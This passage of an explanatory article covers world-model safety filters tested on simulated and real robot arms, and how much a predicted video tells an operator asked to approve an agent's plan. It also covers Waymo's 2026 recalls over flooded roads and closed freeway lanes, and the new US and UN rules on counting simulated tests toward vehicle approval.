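The simplest test was a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the learned model predicted. Three existing filters let the car hit an obstacle. One of them checks for disagreement among several networks, but the networks all made the same wrong prediction. Another compares V with its own training target, and the two stayed consistent because both came from the faulty model. The new filter intervened in time because the car's observed position differed from the model's prediction.

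In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With only the model's natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures. Cao and Bansal then disturbed the model's timing or fed it old images. The filter based on disagreement now failed least often, but it frequently stalled. The new filter completed the task most often.

They also tested the filters on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The 480 runs replayed recorded commands, half from successful throws and half from failed ones. When the camera images were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best rival. Each combination of method, condition and type of throw had only 20 replays, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

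The paper also proves a coverage guarantee, which limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, the limit is 45 per cent of time steps in a very long run and 56 per cent in a ten-second one, and it holds with a probability of at least 75 per cent. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may no longer be true once the filter starts making rescue movements that those runs did not contain. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

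For rare hazards, the filter's more serious limit is that it reacts only after prediction errors occur. A slippery floor causes small prediction errors before it causes a collision, and the filter can respond to them. A child hidden behind a parked van causes no error until the child appears.

### Approving a plan from its predicted video

Suppose an agent shows its operator a video of the predicted future and asks for approval. If the video is the same rollout that the planner used to select the plan, it adds no evidence about whether there will be a collision. The planner in the van example chooses to pull out only when the rollout shows no collision, so the operator sees a collision-free video whether or not pulling out is safe, and the video's likelihood ratio is 1.

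The operator should therefore see new rollouts, generated after the planner has made its choice. These will still leave out any hazards that the model leaves out. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of simulated evaluation depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates and whether the simulated conditions cover the real ones. A video from a second model, trained on different data, would usually be a better check than another video from the first.

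What new rollouts can reveal depends on how the agent chooses them. For example, one way of pouring coffee beans might spill them in 30 per cent of rollouts, and another in 1 in 10,000.

| What the operator sees | Chance of seeing a spill, careless movement | Chance of seeing a spill, careful movement |
|---|---|---|
| One random video | 30% | 0.01% |
| Ten random videos | 97% | 0.1% |
| The result of a successful search for a spill | 100% | 100% |

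One random video is useful mainly for checking what the agent plans to do. If the agent has misunderstood the instruction and is about to pour the beans into the wrong container, nearly every rollout will show that. The video is poor evidence about accidents, because even the careless movement looks fine in 70 per cent of rollouts.

Ten random videos distinguish the two movements well, and the number of spills gives a rough estimate of the spill rate in the model. But they can't distinguish the careful movement from one that spills once in 1,000 attempts, because both will almost always produce ten videos without a spill.

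Methods such as StressDream deliberately search for bad outcomes. The result can show an operator how the beans could spill and where they might land, so the operator can judge the harm and perhaps ask the robot to close the bag first. It does not show how likely the spill is, and a search that finds no bad outcome does not prove that the movement is safe.

Showing only the bad outcome would also be a mistake. If steering turned half of all safe plans into simulated failures, and one plan in 100 were dangerous, an operator would see about 50 alarming videos of safe plans for each dangerous plan, and would probably learn to dismiss such videos. It seems better to label the video as the result of a search and show it with the count from the random rollouts and the model's recall on recorded hazards of the same kind.

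These calculations assume a viewer who notices every spill and understands what each number means. In the collision-recall and steering studies, people labelled finished videos rather than deciding whether a plan should go ahead, so their accuracy does not measure how well an operator would make that decision.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo uses simulation alongside real driving, and the example scenes from its world model include a flooded cul-de-sac.

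On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the American vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes as an interim measure to keep its cars away from places where they were more likely to meet such a flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing it.

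The other recall concerned closed motorway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the other seven, all on 18 May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo began updating the 3,871 affected vehicles on 16 June and resumed motorway driving on 25 June.

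Neither recall report mentions simulation, so we cannot tell from them whether Waymo had simulated such roads or whether any rollout had shown the fault. The cause may not have been a failure to imagine the hazard, because the car in the flood had detected the water and the fault lay in its response.

All 13 events fell on three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet similar roadworks, so a fleet with a long clean record can have seven failures in a day. The fleet's journeys are therefore not independent trials, which the rule of three requires.

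The problem came back in the autumn. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of a later filing, Waymo cars entered closed motorway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. None of the 11 events caused a collision or an injury.

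On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service across the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy.

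A second recall filed that day followed a collision in May. Tiền Phong reports that a Waymo car had stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic, then lost sight of the officer behind crossing vehicles. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that its software had not retained the officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. A test that checks only whether the car recognises a stop signal would not reveal this fault.

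### When simulated tests count towards approval

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. For light vehicles, they require 50,000 miles of road testing at each phase and "a structured safety case" (a written argument for safety), according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 6 per 100,000 miles, about 32 times the rate Kalra and Paddock used for reported crashes by human drivers. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the argument about rare events, and simulation is an obvious source of evidence for it.

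The United Nations has gone further by regulating the simulations themselves. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM. They must also validate their systems through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, so simulation alone is not enough for approval. The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting its performance after deployment.

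A more specific proposal, dated 10 June, would amend the draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of linked programs that runs a virtual test) and identify its limitations. For rare hazards, these records could matter more than high average accuracy. If they state that a toolchain does not model standing water, an approval authority knows to ignore rollouts that show no problems on flooded roads. However, manufacturers can list only the limitations they know about.

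The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the rules exist in two identical sets under separate treaties. Countries in a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, and their version is UN Regulation 185. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same requirements under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

François Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted the rules, expected them to enter into force in January 2027. WAM reported that they would do so about one month after adoption, but Guichard's date is more specific. On his timetable, the adopted rules were not yet in force in late November 2026. The European Union already had an approval rule for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which includes a credibility assessment for virtual tests.

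Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. Britain and the European Commission have made a proposal based on Regulation 185, and GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues. An authority can set a margin for braking distance by comparing simulated stops with stops on a track, but such a comparison gives no margin for a failure that the simulator may omit. The rule of three still applies to track tests for such a failure.
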